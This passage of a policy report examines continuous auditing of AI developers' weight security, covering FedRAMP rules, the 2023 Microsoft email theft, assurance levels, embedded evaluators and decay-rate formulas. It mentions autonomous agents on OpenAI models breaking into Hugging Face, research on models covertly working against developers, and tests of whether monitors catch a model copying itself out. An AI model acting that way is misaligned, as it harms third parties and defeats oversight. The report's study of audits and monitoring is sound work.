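A screenshot of the two-person rule shows an auditor that the setting was on when someone took the screenshot, but not whether it applied to every account or was still on the next day. With checks running every three days, the screenshot would be out of date before the auditor finished her report.

The pilot rules therefore changed what assessors look at. Under FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, assessors were to examine the processes by which a provider checks itself, including whether those processes cover everything they should and whether anyone could tamper with them. They were not to rely on screenshots or other static output, except to test the process that produced it. The draft standard's reasoning was that engineers now change systems so often that waiting for a later audit by separate staff takes too long and costs too much.

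In notes to its final rules on independent assessment, FedRAMP makes the same point more mildly, telling assessors to review the measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that an agency sponsoring a service through the older process may still ask for screenshots, and that the provider should then supply them.

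For the hypothetical developer, the assessor would read the script that lists accounts. She might ask where the script gets its data, who can edit it and who is notified when it fails. She could ask the developer to create a harmless test account that skips the second approval, and see whether the script reports it. If it does, she has some reason to trust the results of the other hundred or so runs that year that she didn't see. She would also want to know whether the script covers every machine that holds the weights, including the test server.

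This is a real improvement on sampling 25 days from the year, but it relies heavily on one visit, and a provider could change the script the week after the assessor leaves. The provider hires the assessor, as it does under SOC 2. But the assessor now reports findings without recommending for or against certification, which FedRAMP decides, so she has a little less reason to please the provider.

There is not much experience with this yet. In its review of the second pilot phase, which ended in March 2026, FedRAMP (2026) counted 14 qualifying submissions. It found that providers could build automated checks into their existing tools and that reviews went faster when assessors had read the code behind the checks. But the assessors were unsure how deeply to test and how much of a service to cover. FedRAMP did not report how many real lapses the checks had caught, which would be the most useful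 number for judging them.

### Summaries instead of raw data

A list of a service's open weaknesses would help an attacker, so FedRAMP prohibits providers from irresponsibly disclosing details in their reports that would probably lead to exploitation. Providers must still give agencies enough information to make decisions about risk. For the emergency account, the developer could say that it found an account with excessive access, rated it N4 and deleted it on a certain date. It should leave out the account's name and how someone could have reached it, at least while either would still help an attacker.

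Agencies therefore receive conclusions and a few facts about each problem, while the access logs stay with the provider. Even the history that agencies' software can collect contains only findings and repairs. The provider decides which details are too sensitive to share, and an agency that only has the summary can't easily tell whether an omission protects the service or the provider's reputation. FedRAMP may demand the sensitive details during a review or an investigation. The provider's updates about an incident must also include indicators of compromise, which are traces that other victims can use to recognise the same attacker.

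FedRAMP's continuous monitoring takes place between a government and companies that want its business. FedRAMP can end a certification, and the agencies have no wish to break into the service, but the rules still keep most of the raw data from the agencies.

### The theft of Microsoft email in 2023

In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which American officials link to China, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included America's commerce secretary and its ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft's cloud email service had FedRAMP approval at the time. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, investigated the theft and published its report in 2024.

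According to the board, the attackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. When a user logs in, Microsoft issues a token, a small file that proves who the user is, and signs it with a signing key. Anyone who holds the key can make tokens for other people's accounts. This key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens let the attackers use it to open government mailboxes. Microsoft had also meant to retire the key in 2021, but it stopped replacing these keys that year after a replacement caused a major outage, and it had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. The board could not establish how the attackers got the key because Microsoft did not know.

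Microsoft's monitoring missed the theft because the forged tokens carried a genuine signature, which made the logins look legitimate. The State Department noticed it because it had paid for a more expensive licence that logged every time someone opened an item in a mailbox, and its analysts had written their own rule to flag unusual entries. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the analysts could easily have dismissed this alert. The department reported the intrusion to Microsoft on 16 June. By then the attackers had been reading some of the mailboxes for at least a month. Customers without the log had no comparable way to see the intrusion, and Microsoft later agreed to provide such logs to more customers without extra charge.

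The 2026 rules might have helped with the old key. A monthly scan for known software flaws would not have flagged it, but the new definition of a vulnerability includes a gap between what a provider documents and what it does. If Microsoft had documented that it replaced these keys regularly, stopping in 2021 would have counted as a vulnerability, and after 192 days Microsoft would have had to list it among its accepted vulnerabilities and explain why. An agency might then have objected. An automated check on the age of keys, running every three days, could have caught the problem sooner.

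This assumes that the certification covered the key, which is far from certain. The key belonged to a system for consumer accounts, and a provider describing its government email service might have seen no reason to include it. If the key was left out, checking the government service more often would have made no difference. An assessor who asked which keys could open a government mailbox might have found the flaw, but she would have had to doubt Microsoft's answer, because Microsoft believed that the consumer key could not open one.

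Faster incident reports would have changed little at the start, because the older rules already required a report within an hour and Microsoft had nothing to report until its customer called. After that, frequent updates with indicators of compromise might have helped other agencies search their own records sooner.

The summaries that the 2026 rules require would not have replaced the State Department's log. In a quarterly report in early June 2023, the cloud provider could have stated in good faith that there had been no incidents, while the attackers were reading the ambassador's email. The department caught them because it had detailed records of its own mailboxes and knew what normal use looked like. A foreign government worried about the theft of a developer's weights is in a weaker position, because the logs that would show someone copying the weights belong to the developer.

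## Continuous assurance proposed and tried at AI developers

Under FedRAMP, the provider runs the automated checks and writes the reports. This is only continuous monitoring, no matter how often the provider does it. Continuous assurance also requires evidence that the developer does not control, like the alert that the State Department's analysts wrote for themselves.

In practice, the difference may depend on a few permissions. If the hypothetical developer emails an auditor the results of its hourly script, which lists the accounts that can reach the weights without a second approval, she has to trust that nobody edited the script or the email. If she can query the cluster's account list herself, or receives a copy of each log entry as soon as the cluster writes it, she can learn of a lapse without anyone at the company deciding to tell her. The developer could still give her a false list,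 but that would require deliberate deception rather than just leaving an embarrassing account out of a report.

### Four levels of confidence

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI employee Miles Brundage, has a detailed proposal for this kind of auditing. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed AVERI's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*. The levels run from basic transparency to verification strict enough for a treaty.

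| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor assumes | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents about it | The company's statements are true | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of logs, security documents, records of decisions, staff interviews | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving her | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
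| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, systems and decisions, with continuous access to relevant internal messages | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampered monitoring, collusion among several parties, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Evasion methods unknown to well-funded designers, undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography |

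The levels rate the auditor's confidence in her findings, whether favorable or unfavorable. For example, after years inside a company, she could conclude at AAL-3 that it protects its model weights poorly.

To check the two-person rule, an AAL-1 auditor would read the policy and ask staff whether they follow it. An AAL-2 auditor would also check old requests in the log and interview the night engineer, but she might never learn of the test server with the forgotten copy. An AAL-3 auditor could search any machine, so she would probably find that copy, but a group of employees who tampered with her monitoring might still deceive her. AAL-4 is meant to catch even that group, through surprise visits, rewards for whistleblowers, and cryptographic and hardware checks.

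Under the proposal, auditors would assess the whole company, because an accurate audit of one system can still leave readers with a false picture of the company. One example in the proposal is a developer with a well-defended public API whose weight storage is comparatively exposed. Developers' SOC 2 reports on their customer products could mislead readers in the same way.

The researchers who designed the levels recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4. An annual cost of $5 million would be only 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the Illinois audit law, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic.

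Money is therefore probably not the main obstacle. The same researchers consider AAL-3 very difficult at best today, and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They also think a party sceptical enough to expect the company to exploit any chance to cheat would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. A rival government is likely to be that sceptical.

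### A certificate that can lapse

Under the proposal, auditors would check each part of a company about as often as it changes. They would assess slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Each training run, release or incident would trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest, including AI system configurations, which can drift as engineers enable a new tool or relax a filter.

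The proposal puts security posture in the slow group, which is reviewed once or twice a year. This is reasonable for the design of a security programme, but a review every six months could easily have missed the emergency account. For model weights, it seems better to keep the vetting of guards in the yearly review and to monitor account permissions automatically, along with other settings that drift.

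The proposal also makes certificates conditional. The auditor records the conditions her finding depends on, and the certificate is valid only while they hold. If one fails, she flags or downgrades the certificate until she has reviewed the change. CMMC's definition of a "current" certification is similar but relies on the contractor to disclose the change.

For the two-person rule, the auditor might certify that nobody can read or copy the weights without a second approval, on these conditions:

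1. Every copy of the weights is on an agreed list of machines.
2. The account check has run on all of those machines within the past two hours.
3. Nobody has changed the check since the auditor last read it.
4. The check has found no account that skips the second approval.

The emergency account breaks the fourth condition on the night of 20 March. The check detects this within an hour or so, and the certificate's status changes to "under review". A crashed script would break the second condition and have the same effect.

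Deleting the account satisfies the fourth condition again, but the certificate should not become valid again until the auditor has examined the outgoing traffic from the period when the account existed. If the developer had not deleted the account until 2 April, the renewed certificate might state that the rule has applied again since that date, that for thirteen days one account could have copied the weights on its own, and that the auditor found no sign of copying. This would be more useful to a government than a simple pass, although it would not prove that nobody took the weights.

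The first condition is the weakest. The copy on the test server had broken it before the auditor signed anything. She could not discover this by checking only the listed machines, and would also have to search for unlisted copies.

Someone also has to decide which changes at an AI developer are serious enough to suspend its certificate, and there is no consensus on this. If every software patch triggered a suspension, governments would soon ignore suspensions, and the proposal warns auditors against overreacting. If the developer decided, it could call an awkward change minor. Access to weights is one of the easier cases, because whether an account can copy the weights on its own is a yes-or-no question, while a model's behaviour may shift gradually and in ways that are hard to measure.

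### Evaluators move in

As far as the public record shows, nobody has yet issued such a certificate for a leading developer's weights. Developers have given outsiders access for other purposes, though. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR assessed whole companies and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, but the participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

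The push for closer access followed a security incident in July 2026, when autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate. According to Reuters, the researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

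The investigators had to notice for themselves that records were missing, though the gaps may have had an innocent explanation. In a log of access to model weights, a single missing entry might be the important one.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that external evaluators should work inside AI developers. It argues that examining a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. This second argument applies even more strongly to theft, since no test of a model can show who is able to copy it.

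In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to do the same. Later that month President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Reuters noted that it left open how to conduct the reviews.

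Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. When Anthropic announced this in September, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a METR team, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. It was also working with SecureBio as an evaluator and was in early talks with Hugging Face, among others.

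### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI followed with agreements covering four organisations. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessments cover the alignment of its models (whether they do what their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. The terms differ considerably.

Apollo Research has the largest announced team. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. They can use selected released and unreleased models, training data, and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. They may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

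METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which let METR set its own priorities within that run and see versions of the model saved during training. OpenAI and METR have also agreed, so far only in outline, on a test of the systems that monitor models for misbehaviour.

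Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot due to start in early December, the shortest engagement with a stated length. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests using a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and the two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

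Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may do valuable work, but an outsider looking for independent evidence would probably give it the least weight of the four.

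None of the tasks OpenAI has announced would examine how well it protects its model weights. The closest is METR's planned monitoring test, which might show whether OpenAI would notice a model trying to copy itself out of the company. That test would reveal little about protection against a bribed engineer or a foreign intruder. METR's new risk assessments at Anthropic could cover weight security, although its earlier review of Anthropic's risk report did not.

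In length and depth, Apollo Research's pilot has some features of AAL-2, while Transluce's is closer to AAL-1. Both are much narrower than the company-wide audits AVERI envisions, and neither provides any assurance about weight theft. METR's access at Anthropic might come closer to AAL-3 if it lasts for years and extends to security.

### Scope and independence

Critics mostly compare OpenAI's agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which carries the NPR story, also reports her complaint that none of the assessors has access to OpenAI's Slack, where employees message one another. This would be a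 serious gap for security, because an engineer who creates an emergency account at night would probably mention it to a colleague on Slack rather than in a policy document.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators after the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI later fired him. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" and said the company was quietly retreating from it. A dismissed employee may have a grievance, but Transluce agrees with him on the main fact, describing its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

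OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz's view seems fair. He welcomes the agreements, calls the partners credible, and finds it plausible that OpenAI has met its commitment under the accord, but he concludes that the company has not met Altman's stronger pledge.

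Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves the members of some teams and dictates different terms to each assessor. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Screening people who will work near a company's most sensitive systems is reasonable in itself, and Transluce lists security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest as the grounds on which OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff. A foreign government might still wonder whom OpenAI had rejected. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October, when METR said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

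### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October Anthropic's position appeared to have softened, at least with some evaluators.

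Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic says that evaluators it has already worked with control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by newer firms. OpenAI says it does not seek approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

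The terms that OpenAI's assessors have since described fit that answer fairly well. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. To publish something it learns from talking to employees, Apollo Research must either establish it independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research may report the refusal.

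Suppose the night engineer tells an evaluator that he habitually creates temporary accounts. Under this rule, she could not publish his remark unless she found such an account in the logs or got OpenAI to confirm the practice.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If a security review had the same restriction, the public would not learn how well unreleased models are protected, and those may be the models a foreign intelligence service most wants. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI describes the committee as independent, but a rival state would be unlikely to see it as separate from OpenAI.

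More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter asking for three minimum conditions for evaluators: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Even if developers accepted all three, a security review would still need some secrecy, because the evidence behind a finding may show an attacker how to get in. Evaluators' right to say that something is missing, and how much it matters, is therefore especially valuable.

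### Objections to permanent access

Permanent access adds work as well as auditors' fees, because somebody has to read everything it produces. After the Hugging Face incident, investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. AVERI's framework partly addresses this problem, arguing that automation may lower costs over time and that slow-moving matters need only occasional review. Access logs are also much more uniform than transcripts of agents at work, so ordinary software could probably handle most of them.

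A harder problem is that an auditor who spends years inside a company may come to depend on it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood stood by their findings about Hugging Face and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in writing and redacting the report. Their admission suggests that even nonprofits with good reputations face this pressure.

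Refusing payment, as Transluce has done, removes only part of this pressure, because OpenAI still decides how much access Transluce gets next. The AAL proposal goes further at AAL-3, where someone other than the developer would pay for the audit, several auditors would take part, and an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. The proposal also suggests waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. These measures would probably help, but they need an oversight body and funding, and the White House accord provided neither.

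Developers worry most about leaks. Evaluators could take trade secrets to a competitor, and an attacker could steal an evaluator's password. According to Reuters, the precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Watching the evaluators would let the developer see what they were looking for, and the ban would strain a small pool of experts. Providing monitored devices on the developer's premises and dividing the work so that no auditor sees everything would harm the audit less. OpenAI is already supplying on-site devices for Transluce's pilot.

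An auditor who checks weight security also needs less than employee-like access. She has to see who can reach the weights and what left the cluster, but she never has to open or copy the weights. The developer could block her account from reading them and let her confirm the block. Her notes would still list the cluster's weak points, so the developer would have to protect the notes almost as carefully as the weights.

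## How quickly security decays between inspections

How often an outsider needs to inspect a developer depends on how quickly the developer's security changes. Posture decay is the loss of a certified state after the assessor has left. It can happen without an attacker or any dishonesty. Its four main causes call for different checks.

### Four causes of decay

The most familiar cause of decay is a changed setting, such as the hypothetical developer's emergency account. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) describes mistakes of this general kind that Anthropic made in March 2026. A misconfigured content management system left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public, and five days later a routine software update accidentally included source code. A script that runs every hour can catch a changed setting if someone has specified the correct one.

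Security also decays when somebody discovers a flaw in software that the developer already uses. Attackers now know a way in, even though nothing on the developer's machines has changed since the assessment. A vulnerability scanner will detect the flaw only if its catalogue of known flaws is up to date.

The assessor's list goes out of date as the developer adds systems and staff. If a research team sets up a test server or a contractor gets an account after 1 March, the list won't include it, so somebody has to search for it.

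The developer may also relax a rule. If management decides that only the newest model needs two approvals, the cluster's settings will still match the written policy but protect less than before, and no scanner will report a fault. To detect the change, someone has to compare the current policy with the version that the assessor used.

### A formula for accidental failures

Suppose that a working control fails at random, at an average rate of λ failures a day, and stays broken until the next check, when somebody repairs it at once. If checks come every T days, the share of time for which the control is broken is:

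1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

Each interval begins with a working control. The chance that it still works t days later is e^(−λt), and the average of that chance over the T days is (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). This is the share of time the control works, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share of time it is broken.

If a control fails once per 180 days on average, it is broken about 57% of the time with yearly checks, 22% with quarterly checks and 0.8% with checks every three days, the interval FedRAMP sets for its Class C services. Nobody has measured this failure rate at an AI developer, so the table also shows a control that fails more often and one that fails less often.

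| Average time until a control fails | Yearly checks | Quarterly checks | Monthly checks | Checks every three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 92% | 69% | 37% | 4.8% |
| 180 days | 57% | 22% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| 5 years | 9.4% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.08% |

The wall of a data centre probably belongs in the bottom row, where a yearly visit is fairly good evidence about the present. An account list that engineers edit every day may be closer to the top row, where a yearly visit is almost worthless as evidence.

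The formula optimistically assumes that every check finds the failure, that repairs take no time, and that failures arrive at a steady rate, whereas real failures cluster around outages and rushed releases. It is too pessimistic in assuming that nobody fixes anything between checks. In the story, a colleague happened to notice the emergency account after thirteen days.

A developer also has many controls, and an attacker may need only one of them to fail. Suppose it has ten, each failing once every 180 days on average, and checks them all on the same day. The same formula applies with ten times the failure rate, so all ten would work at once about 92% of the time with checks every three days, 20% with quarterly checks and 5% with yearly ones.

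### Checks that miss things

Now suppose that each check finds the failure with probability p. A failure that begins on a random day waits T/2 days, on average, for the next check. Finding it takes 1/p checks on average, which adds (1/p − 1) further intervals. The failure therefore lasts this many days on average:

T(1/p − 1/2)

A yearly inspection that detects a failure nine times out of ten leaves it in place for about 223 days on average. An automated script that runs every three days leaves it in place for about 8.5 days, even if it detects the failure only three times out of ten. Frequent checks can therefore make up for a low detection rate, which is a good argument for automation.

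Checking more often doesn't help when p is zero, as with a script that never checks the test server. The formula also treats each check as an independent chance to find a fault, but a script usually finds a given fault every time or never.

Suppose the script, which runs every three days, always detects the kinds of failure that make up 80% of the total. Only the yearly assessor can find the rest, with a 90% chance of finding each one at each assessment. Failures in the first group last 1.5 days on average, and those in the second last 223 days. The average over all failures is about 46 days, nearly all of it due to the second group. Running the script every hour would barely change that average, but extending it to detect more kinds of failure could reduce it a lot.

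### Visits that nobody announces

Controls can fail by accident, but a developer might also weaken one on purpose, for example by suspending the two-person rule for a week to finish a project on time. If staff know when the assessor is coming, they could restore the control before the inspection.

Mathematicians have studied this problem as "inspection games" since the 1960s, at first for arms control. Melvin Dresher's 1962 study for RAND considered an inspector with a limited number of visits over a number of periods, and an opponent who could cheat in one of those periods. An opponent who knows the inspection dates cheats on other days, but if the inspector picks the dates at random, cheating carries some risk on any day.

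Whether that risk deters a developer depends on the possible gain and loss. Suppose the developer gains b from an undetected lapse and loses c if the inspector catches it, and the chance of being caught is q. The developer expects to lose by cheating if qc is greater than (1 − q)b, which means that q must be greater than b/(b + c). If the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from cheating, any chance above 10% is enough.

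Twelve unannounced visits a year would catch a one-day lapse only about 3% of the time, so the penalty would have to be roughly thirty times the gain to deter it. They would catch a thirty-day lapse about two times in three, so a penalty of slightly more than half the gain would be enough. Surprise visits are therefore much better at deterring long lapses than short ones. Twelve scheduled visits would catch neither if the developer could restore the control the day before each visit.

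*Inspection Games*, a 2002 survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, explains that an inspector can gain by announcing the odds of an inspection while keeping the dates secret. The developer can then work out that cheating isn't worth the risk, so the inspector can deter it without first catching anyone.

Randomly timed inspections take longer than regular ones to catch accidental failures. If visits come at completely random times, averaging one a year, the average time from an accidental failure to the next visit is a full year, because a failure is more likely to happen during a long gap between visits than a short one. Evenly spaced yearly visits would cut that to six months. It seems best to run automated checks on a regular schedule to catch accidents, and to add a few unannounced visits to catch deliberate lapses. Neither does much to deter a foreign intelligence service, because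 the inspector can only penalise the developer.

### From disclosure to attack

The best measurements of security decay concern flaws in ordinary software. Most come from companies that sell protection against those flaws, so their more dramatic claims warrant some caution.

In the third quarter of 2026, attackers began exploiting serious flaws an average of three days after public disclosure, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 that Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. Of the 43 newly exploited flaws that Rapid7 tracked, 34 required neither a login nor any action by a user. On 27 October, the American cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies two days to address flaws that attackers were already exploiting in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *CISA gives federal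 agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that nobody yet knew how many attacks had succeeded.

The three-day average covers only the flaws that attackers exploited, so it doesn't mean that every new flaw is an emergency. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) cites Google's finding that attackers had exploited about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. A developer that could predict which flaws attackers would exploit could safely leave most of the others for later.

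Attackers exploit some flaws before anyone discloses them. In 2025, they exploited flaws an average of seven days before the patch was released, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The research company VulnCheck found that 29% of the flaws it newly recorded as exploited in 2025 were exploited on or before the day of disclosure, up from about 24% in 2024. VulnCheck measured from the day a flaw entered the public catalogue, so a few of these may already have been public in a vendor's notice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. A scanner that relies on the catalogue cannot find a flaw before it is listed there, however often the scanner runs.

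The website Zero-Day Clock shows a much steeper trend. It estimates that the average time from discovery to exploitation fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026, and forecasts that it will eventually reach one minute, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*. Part of the fall is probably due to the site counting only flaws that attackers have already exploited. Flaws from 2021 have had five years to be exploited and enter the data, but those from 2026 have had only months, so the slow cases are still missing. VulnCheck, by contrast, found the overall timing in 2025 much the same as in 2024.

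### Repairs take longer than attacks

Finding a flaw every three days has limited use if the repair takes a month and a half. The credit-rating company Moody's found in October 2026 that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use, and 107 days for others. The data date from February and cover flaws disclosed in the two years before that (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*).

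Verizon's annual study of data breaches for 2026 gives a median of 43 days for full patching, up from 32 the year before, according to SecurityWeek. Organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38%. Because so few were fully patched, the median presumably covers only completed repairs, which may be why it is so much shorter than Moody's figure.

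Synack, which sells security testing, reports the opposite trend. Average repair times fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Synack's customers pay to have their flaws found, so they probably care more than most organisations about fixing them. Leading AI developers may be more like those customers than like Verizon's median organisation, but they don't publish their repair times.

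Slow repairs greatly increase the time a control stays broken, even when checks are frequent. If a control fails once every 180 days, checks run every three days and each repair takes 43 days, the control is broken about 20% of the time, compared with 0.8% if repairs were instant. That is nearly as bad as quarterly checks with instant repairs.

### CISA's three-day deadline

On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws within three days. Its order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, ranks flaws by four questions, which CISA (2026) lists in its announcement:

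- Can the public reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate the exploit?
- How much control would the attacker gain?

An agency has three days, 14 days, 60 days or until the next system upgrade to patch a flaw, depending on the flaw and the system it affects. According to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, a Taiwanese news report (陳, 2026), the three-day deadline applies when the flaw is on CISA's list, it affects an exposed system, and the attack either can be automated or gives full control. Weekends count towards the three days.

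Earlier federal deadlines averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026). The order is more practical than it sounds, because at one agency CISA studied, only 1% of flaws would need repair within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could manage it, and Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Agencies must meet the timelines from 7 December 2026.

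For the worst flaws, agencies must also look for signs that an attacker got in before the patch, which CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* describes as "forensic triage". A scheme for protecting model weights should include the same requirement, because a patch closes the way in but does not show who has already used it.

The order has two gaps that matter for model weights. As Mondaq points out, the order's guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch. The order also concentrates on the edge of the network. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026), CISA explained that attackers who are already inside mostly rely on weak settings and valid passwords, which other measures address better than patching does.

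Weights are usually deep inside the network, so their security may decay more through lapses like the emergency account than through unpatched servers. The evidence on how attackers first get in is mixed. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that software flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common route for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's study. In the incidents Rapid7 handled in 2025, however, valid accounts without a second login step accounted for 44% of break-ins and software flaws for 25%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. Patching times, the best-measured part of decay, may therefore miss much of what matters for a restricted cluster.

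### How long intruders stay

Dwell time is the number of days between an attacker's entry and somebody noticing. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases where North Koreans had obtained IT jobs at the victim company. The latter cases are relevant to a developer that hires quickly.

Both medians exclude undiscovered intrusions, so the true figures are probably higher. In 52% of Mandiant's cases, the victim found the first evidence itself. In the rest, the victim learned of the intrusion from someone else.

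Some spies stay in a network much longer. Kutscher describes BRICKSTORM, a tool that attackers install on network equipment such as routers, where ordinary security software usually can't run. Intruders using it have stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time anyone notices the intrusion, the records of how the attackers got in are gone.

If the assessor visits once a year, her visit has about a one-in-three chance of falling within a 122-day intrusion. With quarterly visits, at least one would always fall within it. She still has to look for an intruder as well as check the settings. If forty checks, one every three days, each had an independent 5% chance of finding the intruder, the chance of finding him within 122 days would be about 87%. With BRICKSTORM the misses are not independent, because a check that doesn't cover the inside of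 the router will fail every time for the same reason.

### Payment-card firms between assessments

Verizon's figures on payment-card security come closest to a direct measurement of decay across a whole standard. They cover PCI DSS, the standard that Heartland and Target had passed before their breaches. According to Digital Transactions, organisations carry out interim assessments between their annual ones, and Verizon treats these interim assessments as reasonable evidence of how many controls stayed in place.

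| Period | Firms fully compliant at the interim assessment |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2017 | 52.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2015 | 48.4% |
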